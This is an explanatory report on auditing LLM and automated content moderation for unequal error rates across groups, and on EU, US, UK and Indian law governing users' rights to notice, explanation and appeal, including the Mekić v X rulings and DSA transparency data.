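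A platform can reduce the problem by having several people judge each post independently, including people who know the dialect or community concerned. It should keep each answer, not just the majority vote, because a majority of outsiders can outvote the one annotator who understands a phrase. It can then calculate the error rates twice, once with the community annotators' answers and once with everyone else's. If a group has higher error rates both times, the finding does not depend on whose judgment the platform trusts.

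The results also depend on how many annotators must agree on a label. For one dataset, Shukla and colleagues initially counted a comment as hateful only when every annotator found it offensive. When they included comments on which annotators disagreed, AutoMod caught an even smaller share. Publishing results at several levels of agreement lets readers see how much of a gap comes from disputed cases.

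### Random audits

An audit should sample from everything users publish. A sample of removed posts can reveal precision but not missed violations. Successful appeals are even narrower evidence, because many people never appeal and some groups may appeal less often than others.

A purely random sample has to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 2 and 3 percent, a platform needs about 3,800 rule-abiding posts from each group. If 1 percent of posts break the rule, a random sample of that size would contain only about 38 violations, too few to estimate the false negative rate reliably.

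Stratified sampling makes the work manageable:

1. For each group, divide all posts into those the model removed, those it nearly removed and those it considered safe.
2. Draw posts at random from each category, taking a larger share from the first two.
3. Give annotators the post, the conversation and the rule, but not the model's verdict, which could influence them.
4. Weight the results. If the platform reviews one in 1,000 of the posts considered safe, each violation found there stands for about 1,000.
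5. Calculate the error rates for each group with confidence intervals.

The safe category needs a substantial sample, even though reviewers will find few violations in it. Each missed violation they find there changes the estimate by 1,000, so reviewing only a handful of posts would make the estimate very unstable. The platform should also use the same procedure for demotions and for posts that selection rules never send to the model.

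### When nobody knows who belongs to which group

Many platforms don't ask users about their ethnicity, religion or sexuality, often for good reasons. A database of gay users would be dangerous if it leaked or if a hostile government demanded it. European data protection law also restricts collecting this information. A platform may sincerely say that it can't measure bias against groups whose members it can't identify.

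A platform can begin by comparing errors across language, country and dialect. For other traits, it can invite a random sample of users to answer a confidential survey and let an outside researcher match the answers to enforcement records. The platform need not store the answers in its moderation system. Pagan and colleagues used people with known demographics in their experiment on ranking. Users who volunteer for the survey may differ from those who don't, but the platform can partly correct for this.

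A platform can also estimate group membership statistically, for instance from surnames and neighbourhoods. Individual guesses will often be wrong, so the platform should use them only for group averages and never to decide a case. Random mistakes in these guesses make real gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose the false positive rate is 2 percent for group A and 4 percent for group B, the groups are the same size, and the estimate classifies 80 percent of each group's members correctly. The platform would measure rates of 2.4 and 3.6 percent, a gap of 1.2 percentage points when the real gap is 2.

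If the platform knows how often its estimates of group membership are wrong, it can correct for that, but the errors may not be random. A program that identifies Black users by their dialect will mostly find people who use the dialect heavily, and a moderation model may misclassify those same people's posts most often. The measured gap in moderation errors would then be too large for the group as a whole. Comparing the estimates with a small survey would reveal the problem.

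Data can also be missing because a company chooses not to collect it. Haimson and colleagues recount press reports that Facebook researchers in 2019 tested a proposed system for Instagram and found Black users 50 percent more likely than white users to have their accounts automatically disabled. Managers reportedly stopped the research and later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias. The figure covers all disabled accounts, not just those disabled by mistake, so it did not prove that the system was biased, but it was a good reason to continue the research.

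### Language models, older classifiers and people

The available comparisons favour language models on overall accuracy. In a small test of policy-as-prompt, Shukla and colleagues gave seven models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, the text of Twitch's community guidelines and had them classify 10,000 comments. Twitch's AutoMod caught few hateful comments by comparison. The study compared overall performance and did not establish whether the models' mistakes were more evenly distributed across groups than AutoMod's.

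A model that uses context should react less than older tools did to single words such as "gay", but Dorn and colleagues' results on reclaimed slurs are a reason for caution. BSR's findings on Arabic show that human reviewers are not a neutral standard either.

Meta's figure of 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers is an average, and errors may still have risen for some groups. Suppose human reviewers wrongly penalise 2 percent of harmless posts in every group. A new model lowers the rate to 1.6 percent for a majority that writes 90 percent of the posts, and raises it to 3 percent for a minority that writes the rest. The overall rate falls from 2 to 1.74 percent, which is 13 percent fewer mistakes, but the minority's rate rises by 50 percent. Nothing suggests that this happened at Meta, but the published average is consistent with it.

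A platform could compare how often its old classifier, its ordinary reviewers and its language model make errors for each group by giving all three the same audit sample and checking their decisions against the annotators' answers. It would need to do this before dismissing the reviewers, because it could not measure their performance afterwards.

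## Which legal rights attach to an enforcement decision

A platform with equal error rates across groups can still wrongly penalise a user. That user then needs a way to find out about the decision, dispute it and get it corrected. In the European Union, a user's rights depend mainly on four facts.

| Fact | What follows in the EU |
|---|---|
| Size of the platform | Every service that hosts users' content owes them reasons. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets need not run a complaint system. Those with at least 45 million monthly EU users must also assess risks to fundamental rights. |
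| Location of the user | The DSA protects users in the EU, wherever the platform is based. |
| Kind of penalty | Removal, demotion, loss of payments and suspension all trigger a right to reasons. |
| Degree of automation | If software alone makes a decision with serious effects, data protection law adds further rights. |

The list of penalties in Article 17(1) is narrower than the DSA's definition of content moderation. *Principles of the Digital Services Act* (Husovec, 2024) explains that the broad definition mostly sets transparency duties, while users get procedural rights only for the listed penalties. The list does not clearly include a warning label that leaves a post just as visible.

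The hypothetical Lagos student has no rights under the DSA while living in Nigeria, but would have them during an exchange year in Lisbon, even with the same account and nationality. Nigeria's Data Protection Act 2023 includes a right concerning automated decisions, but it also requires a legal or similarly significant effect, and losing one joke probably doesn't meet that threshold.

A user covered by the DSA should receive reasons for the penalty (Article 17). The user can then complain to the platform (Article 20), go to an outside dispute body (Article 21) or sue. The user does not have to complain to the platform before suing.

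### How a platform must apply its rules

Article 14 of the DSA applies to providers of every size. A platform must describe in its terms the restrictions it imposes and its use of algorithms and human review. Under Article 14(4), it must apply and enforce those restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner", with due regard to the rights and interests of everyone involved. These include the fundamental rights in the EU Charter, such as freedom of expression.

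The DSA doesn't define the three adjectives, so how they apply to language models has to be inferred. Diligence plausibly includes testing a prompt on the platform's own rules and in each language it moderates. Equally accurate prompts can disagree about the same post, as they did in the Spotify experiment, so a platform that had never compared prompts would struggle to show that it had taken care.

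Objectivity means the verdict should follow from the rule and the relevant facts. If changing "Lagos" to "Leeds" in a post makes a model classify a joke as a threat, the platform isn't applying its rule objectively. Proportionality concerns the penalty. A platform may be justified in hiding a doubtful post until a person checks it, but one such post will rarely justify hiding the whole account.

Article 14(4) does not always favour leaving posts up. The person a post threatens is also one of the parties whose rights count.

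It is less clear whether users can challenge the rule itself under Article 14(4), which covers "applying and enforcing" restrictions. Under Recital 47, part of the DSA's explanatory preamble, providers should also avoid arbitrariness and discrimination when designing restrictions, but recitals guide interpretation and don't create duties on their own. A user penalised for a reclaimed slur therefore has a stronger case that the platform misapplied its ban than that it should never have adopted one.

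Article 14(4) matters because human rights law mainly binds states. In a dispute over restrictions that Meta imposed in 2021, the Ghent Court of Appeal held that a Belgian politician could not invoke freedom of expression directly against the company. *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) reports that the court took freedom of expression into account only indirectly, through Meta's duty to perform its contract in good faith. Germany's Federal Court of Justice also used contract law in 2021, when it held Facebook's removal and suspension terms invalid because they did not guarantee users notice, reasons and a chance to respond. Article 14(4) gives courts a more direct starting point, but it doesn't specify a remedy for users if a platform breaches it, so they still have to rely on national law or complain to a regulator.

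### When data protection law adds rights

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so the person doesn't have to object first, as Bristows points out in *Who is making the (automated) decisions*.

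The three exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Platforms will usually rely on the contract exception, and must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

Stricter conditions apply to data about matters such as religion, ethnicity, health or sexuality. A platform that puts users' whole profile text into a prompt may unintentionally use such data in automated decisions, which is another reason to leave profile text out by default.

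Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in these decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, CJEU (2025), where a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

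A platform could produce that kind of explanation by running a paired test on the student's case. The result would show whether the location affected the decision, but not why the model classified the words as a threat.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must submit the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

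### Mekić v X

An instructive case began on 11 October 2023, when Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral student researching automated decisions, posted a link on X to a news story about critics of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's software reacted to the Dutch word for child pornography and restricted his account. X stopped suggesting the account to people who typed its name, and hid its posts from search results and from the timelines of people who did not follow it.

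X did not tell Mekić about the restriction, and he found out from other users. On 16 October X reviewed the case, decided that the post broke no rule and lifted the restriction, again without telling him. Mekić sued without a lawyer, and the Amsterdam District Court gave two rulings in July 2024. Court of Amsterdam (2024) dealt with the contract and the DSA, and Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) dealt with the GDPR.

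| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| X broke its contract | Upheld, with $1.87 in damages for the lost days of a paid subscription |
| X acted unlawfully by breaking Article 17 of the DSA | The court found a breach but refused a formal declaration |
| X must provide a usable contact point (Article 12 of the DSA) | Upheld, with a penalty of €100 a day, up to €100,000 |
| X must disclose personal data and explain the automated decision | Largely upheld, with a penalty of €4,000 a day |
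| X must disclose a blacklist entry and a report to a US child-protection centre | Rejected, because Mekić could not show that either existed |

X relied on terms that let it stop its paid services at any time and for any reason. The court held those terms unfair under EU consumer law. X also argued that it handled too many posts to send everyone an explanation. The judge answered that X's size did not excuse it from this duty, since the DSA imposes additional duties on large platforms.

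The court refused to issue the declaration on Article 17 because Mekić had learned the reasons during the case and claimed no harm from the breach. In *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*, Golunova (2024) writes that the court "declared" violations of Articles 12 and 17, but the formal orders contain no such declaration.

In the data protection case, X argued that the decision was not automated because people had set the software's parameters. The court rejected this because no person had taken part in the decision to restrict Mekić's account. It also found that the decision's effect on him was significant, since he used the account professionally and a report to the American centre could have had grave consequences, though there was no evidence that X had sent one.

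The court faulted X for not telling Mekić about the restriction, its logic and its likely consequences, but did not criticise the company for restricting the account while it investigated. The court ordered X to disclose the factors behind the decision, along with the account's reputation scores, its labels and its entries in Guano, an internal log of actions taken on accounts. It added that the right of access did not extend to the algorithm itself.

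X offered some of the information on condition that Mekić sign a confidentiality agreement, but he refused. X then asked the court to lift or reduce the penalty payments and lost, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. X eventually released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out and appealed.

*Het inzagerecht ex art. 15 AVG en het beroep op gerechtvaardigde belangen* (Irion, Leerssen and Metikoš, 2025), an expert opinion for the appeal, applies *Dun & Bradstreet* to moderation. It argues that a platform must explain the specific decision, because a user who is told only that an account broke the rules at some point for some reason has nothing to dispute.

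The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026 after reading the unredacted notes section by section. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), X could not show that revealing its labels for spam, advertising or adult content to this user would cause concrete harm. X could withhold employees' names. It could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, which might help people who run bots, but it had to give the day of each action.

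In answers to parliament, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, the Dutch state secretary for justice, van Bruggen (2026), described the ruling as an application of Article 15, not a new interpretation, and accepted that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances. The ruling is still useful to other users in the EU. X's "Under the Hood" file gives monthly totals without identifying the labelled posts, and a formal access request should produce considerably more.

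### What counts as automated

In *Mekić*, no person reviewed the restriction before it took effect. A decision is harder to classify when a model recommends removal and a reviewer almost always agrees.

In *SCHUFA*, CJEU (2023), the German credit agency SCHUFA had given a bank a score predicting whether a customer would repay a loan. The bank made the final decision, but a low score led it to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", according to a passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, companies could avoid Article 22 by calling the score mere preparation.

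The same reasoning could cover a model's decision that reviewers routinely accept. The comparison is imperfect because *SCHUFA* involved two companies, and the customer risked getting an explanation from neither. A platform that runs both the model and the review team can't claim that another company holds the explanation. The test in the Amsterdam GDPR ruling fits moderation better. It requires human intervention by a person who has the authority to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A contractor who has 10 seconds and can't see the post that the flagged one replies to would probably not meet that test.

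Reviewers should usually agree with an accurate model, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that they are rubber-stamping its verdicts. A platform can test whether they are by adding 100 verdicts it knows are wrong to the review queue, without letting them affect real users. Reviewers who reverse 90 of them are exercising judgment, but if they reverse only 10, the model is effectively making the decisions even though people confirm them.

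### What counts as significant

The Amsterdam court applied guidelines from EU data protection authorities, under which the question is whether a decision could seriously affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a lasting effect, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. It found that a restriction of about five days was enough because it affected a professional account. The Ghent court found that demotion met the standard for a politician who needed to reach voters, but that removing individual posts and putting warnings on the page did not.

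Both findings depended on the user's occupation. Even if the Lagos student were in Lisbon, they would struggle to show that demoting one joke had a significant effect. A suspension is easier to bring under Article 22, especially if it is permanent, because the same guidelines list cancelling a contract as an example of a legal effect, and closing an account ends the user's contract with the platform. It is less clear that Article 22 covers a temporary suspension of a little-used account.

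Meta had not involved a person in demoting the Belgian politician or provided a way to contest the demotion. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) reports damages of €27,279.03. But these rulings came from national courts and concerned particular facts, and the Ghent court expressly warned against applying its judgment automatically to other cases. A platform that doesn't want to investigate each user's career would do better to offer human review of every suspension and every account-wide demotion.

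### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. It would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. People would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

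The package would also let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. That could matter in cases like *Mekić*, where X pointed out that Mekić was a journalist who might want to write about its systems. The district court replied that a secondary motive would not make the request abusive.

The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. In June 2026 van Bruggen still said the Dutch government intended to work on revising the GDPR. The rulings discussed here interpret the original wording, so anyone relying on them should check which text was in force on the date of the decision.

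### Discrimination law

EU law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected trait. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify indirect discrimination if the rule or practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

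Two judgments show how difficult location is to classify. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district but within reach elsewhere. The Court of Justice held that this could be direct discrimination if the company had acted because of the residents' ethnicity, and could otherwise be indirect. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a lender demanded extra identification from a customer born outside the EU. The Court found no ethnic discrimination, because country of birth does not by itself establish someone's ethnicity.

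A platform that penalises posts from one mostly minority neighbourhood therefore runs a greater legal risk than one that treats all users outside the EU differently. The second policy may still be unfair or break other laws.

If a user presents facts that suggest discrimination, the platform has to prove that none occurred. Paired tests and group error rates could supply such facts. They could also defeat the platform's claim that its current prompt is necessary, if they show that another prompt is just as accurate and has a smaller gap between groups.

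The main weakness of EU discrimination law is its limited coverage. The directive on race and ethnicity applies to services available to the public, which probably include social media accounts. Another directive covers sex discrimination in services but exempts media content. The EU directives prohibit discrimination based on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation only in employment, so a gay bar that loses its Instagram account has no sexual orientation claim under them.

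National laws often go further. In the Ghent case, the politician also alleged discrimination based on political belief under Belgian law, but the court found it unnecessary to decide that claim. Article 14(4) of the DSA may fill part of the gap, since the Charter's ban on discrimination covers sexual orientation, religion and political opinion.

### Duties to assess systemic risk

Individual claims are badly suited to uncovering unequal error rates, because users can't see other people's cases. Article 34 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create for fundamental rights, including non-discrimination. They must do this every year and before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as changing the moderation system or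 testing its algorithms.

Replacing human reviewers with language models across a large platform would probably require a new assessment. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 into whether X had carried one out before adding features based on its Grok model. That case mainly concerns harmful material such as manipulated sexual images, not wrongful penalties. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, also concerned matters other than wrongful penalties, including misleading blue checkmarks. So far, these assessment duties have done more to make platforms document discrimination risks than to establish how large a gap between groups is unlawful.

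The EU AI Act adds little to users' rights over enforcement decisions. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of AI's role in certain decisions, but only where the system appears on a list of high-risk uses. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing, but not content moderation. A creator who earns a living on a platform might argue that an AI decision to cut off payments falls under the list's worker-management category, but would have to show a work-related relationship with the platform. Most users will have to rely on the DSA and the GDPR.

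### The United States, Britain and India

Other countries give users different combinations of these rights.

| | Reasons for a penalty | Review outside the platform, apart from courts | Rule on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Required | Yes, not binding | Restricted if solely automated and significant |
| United States | Required only by contested state laws | None | No general federal right |
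| United Kingdom | No general duty | None | Mostly allowed, with safeguards |
| India | Required of large platforms | Yes, binding | Platforms must review some detection tools for bias |

In the United States, the law mainly protects the platform. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields it from most lawsuits over removing or keeping users' posts. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a user can't normally invoke it against a private platform. The platform, however, can invoke it against a law that regulates its moderation.

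Texas and Florida passed laws to give users more rights when platforms remove their content. The Texas law requires large platforms to explain removals and decide appeals, generally within 14 business days. Florida's requires a "thorough rationale" within seven days. Both laws also limit what platforms may remove. One federal appeals court upheld the Texas law, while another blocked Florida's explanation requirement as too burdensome, noting that YouTube had removed over a billion comments in one quarter.

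In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because the lower courts had not considered all the ways the laws could apply. The Court told them to decide, for each type of service, whether the duty to explain unduly burdens the platform's own expression. The majority also wrote that selecting and arranging posts for a feed can be protected speech.

In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a person has made the expressive choice the First Amendment protects if a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and a language model decides what that means. A platform that writes a detailed policy into its prompt would have a better claim to that protection, because its staff have chosen what to prohibit.

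Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to accept complaints from users whose posts they remove as illegal. The largest services, once the regulator Ofcom has placed them in "Category 1", must also follow their own terms consistently when they remove posts or suspend users, and tell users that they can sue for breach of contract. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version of Article 22, so companies can now make most significant decisions automatically if they inform people and offer human intervention, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data. The Equality Act 2010 is broader than the EU discrimination directives because it covers religion, disability and sexual orientation in services as well as employment.

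India's IT Rules of 2021 go further than the DSA by requiring platforms with more than five million registered users in India to notify users before removing certain prohibited content of theirs on the platform's own initiative. The platform must also let the user challenge the removal. Since March 2023 users have also been able to appeal to committees whose orders bind the platform. But the government appoints those committees, so a user whose post criticised the government has reason to doubt their independence.

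### Whether individual rights suit moderation at this scale

Evelyn Douek, a legal scholar at Stanford Law School, has argued that regulators rely too much on correcting decisions one at a time. A platform makes millions of decisions a day, and most errors come from much earlier choices, such as how it writes a rule, sets a threshold or assigns staff to a language. Individual appeals mainly help people with the time and confidence to use them, and can make a system look accountable while its design stays the same. Explaining each decision also costs money and may help spammers avoid detection.

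*Mekić* supports much of this criticism. A specialist in the subject litigated for two and a half years to establish what X had to disclose about a five-day restriction. The judgments did not require X to stop using a word filter that flagged criticism of a surveillance plan as child abuse.

But without the individual case, outsiders would not have known about that error. An audit can measure how often a system fails but will not restore anyone's account, so the DSA's combination of individual remedies and risk assessments is more sensible than either alone. Leerssen has also raised the problem of cost, but considers it mostly theoretical for now because many platforms still fail to give users the explanations the law requires. Language models weaken the cost argument further, since a platform that can afford to have a model judge every post can probably afford to send an automatic notice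 when it penalises one.

Human review is much more expensive than automated review, so there is a good case for reserving the most thorough procedures for the heaviest penalties. Husovec partly agrees with Douek's suggestion that procedural rights should vary with the severity of the penalty, with account terminations and payment disputes getting more protection than a label on sensitive content.

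The right to notice should not depend on severity in the way the other rights do. Leerssen points out that users can detect removal from search results by searching for themselves, but may never prove that a platform has shown their posts to fewer people. Mekić could use the other rights only because people who had looked for his account told him it was missing.

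## Writing the statement of reasons

Mekić found out about the restriction on his account from other users because X had not sent the notice that Article 17 of the DSA requires. Under the text published by the Council of the EU, a platform must give affected users a statement of reasons by the date a restriction takes effect, "regardless of why or how it was imposed". The platform must therefore send this notice whether the decision was made by a language model or a human reviewer.

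### Which restrictions require a notice

Article 17 covers restrictions on a post's visibility, on payments, on access to all or part of the service, and on the account itself. It applies when the platform imposes a restriction on the ground that the content is illegal or breaks its terms. Visibility restrictions include demotion, and Recital 55 explicitly mentions shadow banning as well.

Demotion is the hardest category to define, because every ranking system places some posts below others. Husovec relies on the article's reference to "specific items of information". A platform that changes its ranking to show less violent content in general only has to disclose the change publicly, but if it targets particular posts, for instance by importing a blacklist, it has to notify each author. Blurring an image behind a warning label probably requires a notice too.

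An LLM adjudicator usually makes individual decisions. For example, it finds that a reply breaks the spam rule, and the platform's code then ranks that reply lower. It is less clear whether a model makes such a decision when it gives every post a quality score that the ranking system combines with many other signals. The platform could argue that a low score reflects a preference rather than a finding that the post broke a rule. That argument is weak if the lowest score means "spam" and the platform's terms prohibit spam.

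A platform does not have to provide a statement under Article 17 if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if it is carrying out an authority's order under Article 9, which has its own rules for informing the user. The remaining exception, for spam, is more difficult for automated systems.

### When a spam label removes the right to notice

Article 17(2) exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which Recital 55 describes as content spread by intentionally manipulating the service, for example with bots or fake accounts. The exception is narrow. Husovec points out that it would not usually cover war propaganda, which can be deceptive and high-volume without being commercial. It would also not cover a single advertisement from a real shop, since one post is not high-volume.

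The exception depends on what the content is, not on what the platform believes it is. If a model mistakes a genuine reply for spam, the platform still owes its author a notice. But a platform that trusts the model won't send one, so the author may never learn of the mistake or complain about it.

Suppose a model labels a million replies a day as spam and is right about 98 percent of them. The other 20,000 replies are shown to fewer people without notice, and almost none of these errors would appear in the platform's complaint figures.

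The right to complain under Article 20 has no spam exception. Users have at least six months to complain, and that period starts only when the platform informs them of the decision. A user who discovers an unannounced demotion a year later can therefore argue that the period never began, but this doesn't help users who never discover the demotion.

A platform can reduce the problem by deciding separately whether a post is spam and whether to withhold the notice. For its reply-spam check, for example, X asks a model to find "coordinated spam", which may be a wider category than the exception in Article 17 covers. Before withholding a notice, the platform should have evidence for each part of the exception, such as many near-identical advertisements from accounts that show signs of automation. If in doubt, it should send the notice. It should also have people review a random sample of the cases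 in which it sent no notice, since users can't report those errors.

### What the notice must contain

Article 17(3) lists six elements, (a) to (f). Suppose the Lagos student is in Lisbon for the exchange year when the platform's model wrongly removes "I will kill you if you spoil the ending". The table compares two invented notices, one stock and one adequate, element by element.

| Element | Stock notice | Adequate notice |
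|---|---|---|
| (a) The penalty, where it applies and for how long | "We removed your post." | "On 3 November 2026 we removed your reply 'I will kill you if you spoil the ending' in all countries. The removal is permanent unless you successfully contest it. We have not restricted your account." |
| (b) The facts and circumstances relied on | Missing | "Another user reported the reply to us as a violent threat under our own rules. We considered your reply and the post it answers: 'Just finished the finale. Nobody is ready.'" |
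| (c) The use of automation | "We use technology and review teams to keep our community safe." | "Software flagged the reply, and a language model decided that it broke our rules. No person reviewed the decision." |
| (d) The legal ground, if the platform considers the content illegal | Not applicable | "We based this decision on our rules, not on the law." |
| (e) The contractual ground, and why the content breaks it | "Your post goes against our Community Standards." | "Our rule on violent threats prohibits threats to kill or injure a person but allows jokes. The model read 'I will kill you' as a threat to the person you answered. It found no sign in the conversation that you were joking." |
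| (f) The ways to contest the decision | "If you disagree, you can request a review." | "You can complain to us free of charge until 31 May 2027, take the case to a certified dispute body or go to court. You do not have to complain to us first. This page explains each option." |

The stock notice fails on almost every element. It does not identify the post, and its sentence about technology would be just as true if a person had made the decision. The adequate notice leaves out the identity of the user who reported the reply, because Article 17(3)(b) allows a platform to reveal it only where "strictly necessary". Recital 54 gives intellectual property cases as an example.

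Article 17(4) requires all the information in the notice to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances" and to reasonably allow the user to make effective use of the ways to contest the decision. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, object that the quoted phrase has no benchmark or official guidance, which leaves platforms to decide how much detail to give.

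The second requirement is easier to apply. The student could answer the stock notice with little more than "I did nothing wrong", but could answer the adequate one by pointing out that "the finale" is the last episode of a series and that the reply is a joke about spoilers. A platform can test its notices by giving each one, along with the post, to somebody who has not seen the case file. If that person can't work out which fact or which reading of the rule to dispute, the notice is too vague. A notice is also probably too vague if the platform could send it unchanged to a user who had broken a different rule.

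Husovec sees nothing in Article 17 that prevents platforms from sending automated notices, and expects the largest platforms to send them. Language models arguably raise the standard for these notices, because a platform that can generate an explanation for each case will struggle to show that stock text was as specific as "reasonably possible". However, a detailed explanation that misstates the cause of the verdict could lead the student to dispute the wrong point.

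### Whether the notice must mention location or follower count

Article 17 does not mention user metadata, so whether the statement must disclose it depends on how one reads the article's general wording. The best argument for disclosure is element (b), because "facts and circumstances relied on" is broad enough to include facts about the account, and the six elements are a minimum. The purpose of Article 17(4) supports the same reading. If the model treated the joke as a threat partly because the account's location was Lagos, a student who doesn't know this can't argue that the model misjudged Nigerian English or discriminated.

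The argument against disclosure starts with the words "relied on", which suggest the grounds for the decision rather than every piece of data in the prompt. A model may receive a dozen fields that make no difference. Listing them all would make the notice harder to understand, and Article 17(4) also requires clarity. Element (e) requires an explanation of why the content breaks the rule, but no information about its author.

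Element (c) could support either side. In *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why*, a legal analysis of X's August code release, onyxdigital (2026) reads it as requiring a platform to disclose only that it used automation, not how the classifier works. The wording is slightly broader, since it requires information on "the use made of automated means" and gives automated detection as one example, but it probably doesn't require platforms to publish prompts or model internals. Even on the narrow reading, element (b) would still apply to the location, which is a fact about the user, not a detail of the software.

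The better view is that disclosure should depend on whether the field affected the outcome:

- If code used the field to set the penalty, as when a past violation turns a removal into a suspension, the notice should say so.
- If changing Lagos to Leeds reliably changes the verdict in this case over repeated runs, the system relied on the location in any ordinary sense, and the notice should mention it.
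- If the change has no effect, the notice can leave the location out.
- If follower count only determined whether the model examined the reply, the text is less clear. Elements (b) and (c) both cover how a case began, so a careful platform would add a sentence such as "We check replies under widely followed accounts".

A platform that includes an account's location in its prompt but never tests how that affects decisions can't know whether its notices are complete. If it would be embarrassed to tell the student that the account's location counted against the joke, it should remove location from the prompt. Users can also request their data under the GDPR, but they have to know about the decision first.

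### What platforms report

The clearest public evidence comes from the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission has run since 25 September 2023. All hosting services must send statements of reasons to users, but only online platforms must also file them in the database, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The entries leave out the moderated content for privacy reasons, so researchers can't check whether an explanation fits the post. A user's notice may also be more or less detailed than its entry in the database.

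In September 2026 the European Commission's front page for the database listed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had marked 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated. That percentage is a poor guide to social media, because a few marketplaces dominate the totals. Maynard warns of this in *EU DSA*, a project that summarises the database by month, and reports that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

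*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analyses all 630 million statements of reasons that eight large social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. X marked almost none as automated, although nearly all its entries recorded a decision on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible for manual work. Facebook and Instagram marked none as fully automated, even though their mandatory transparency reports describe extensive automated moderation.

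*Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) recounts earlier findings of the same contradiction in X's claim to moderate by hand. The paper studied 439 million statements that the same eight platforms filed between September 2023 and January 2024. Most of the decisions were automated, and platforms applied 99 percent of them uniformly across the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area. Platforms did not have to report the language of a post, so it was hard to check from the database whether automated decisions affected posts in one language more than others.

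The database entries matter to users because data protection law gives them extra rights over decisions that software makes alone. If Meta's notices matched its entries, no Facebook user would learn that software alone had decided their case. The automation fields also don't distinguish a language model from a keyword filter, so the database can't show how quickly platforms are adopting LLM adjudicators.

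Trujillo and colleagues also compared the number of actions in the two sources. The table shows, in millions, the actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their terms.

| Platform | Database | Platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
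| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| X | None | 20.87 |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 | 29.95 |

X filed only about 220,000 statements, all about allegedly illegal content, so its demotions for breaking X's own rules seem to be missing from the database. This doesn't prove that X failed to notify the affected users, and differences in how platforms count actions could explain some of the other gaps. Trujillo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can show that two sources disagree but not which one is right. Still, the Commission introduced common templates for the reports, starting with this period, so that outsiders could make such comparisons.

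The platforms that did file entries often filed them late. The law requires filing "without undue delay", but the median delay between a decision and its entry was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X. LinkedIn and Snapchat generally filed on the day of the decision.

### How vague the stated grounds are

Platforms almost always cite their own terms rather than a law. Ranucci and colleagues report that *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the database, estimated that over 99.8 percent of statements did so. A notice can cite a platform's terms precisely, as the adequate notice to the Lagos student does, so this figure does not measure vagueness, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

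The category "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" is a better sign of vagueness, because a platform can select it without identifying the rule. It was the most common category on the Commission's front page in September 2026. Reviewing earlier research, Ranucci and colleagues report that platforms seldom fill in the optional fields for further detail and that free-text explanations are often formulaic. In one study they cite, nearly half the platforms gave no meaningful information beyond the compulsory category.

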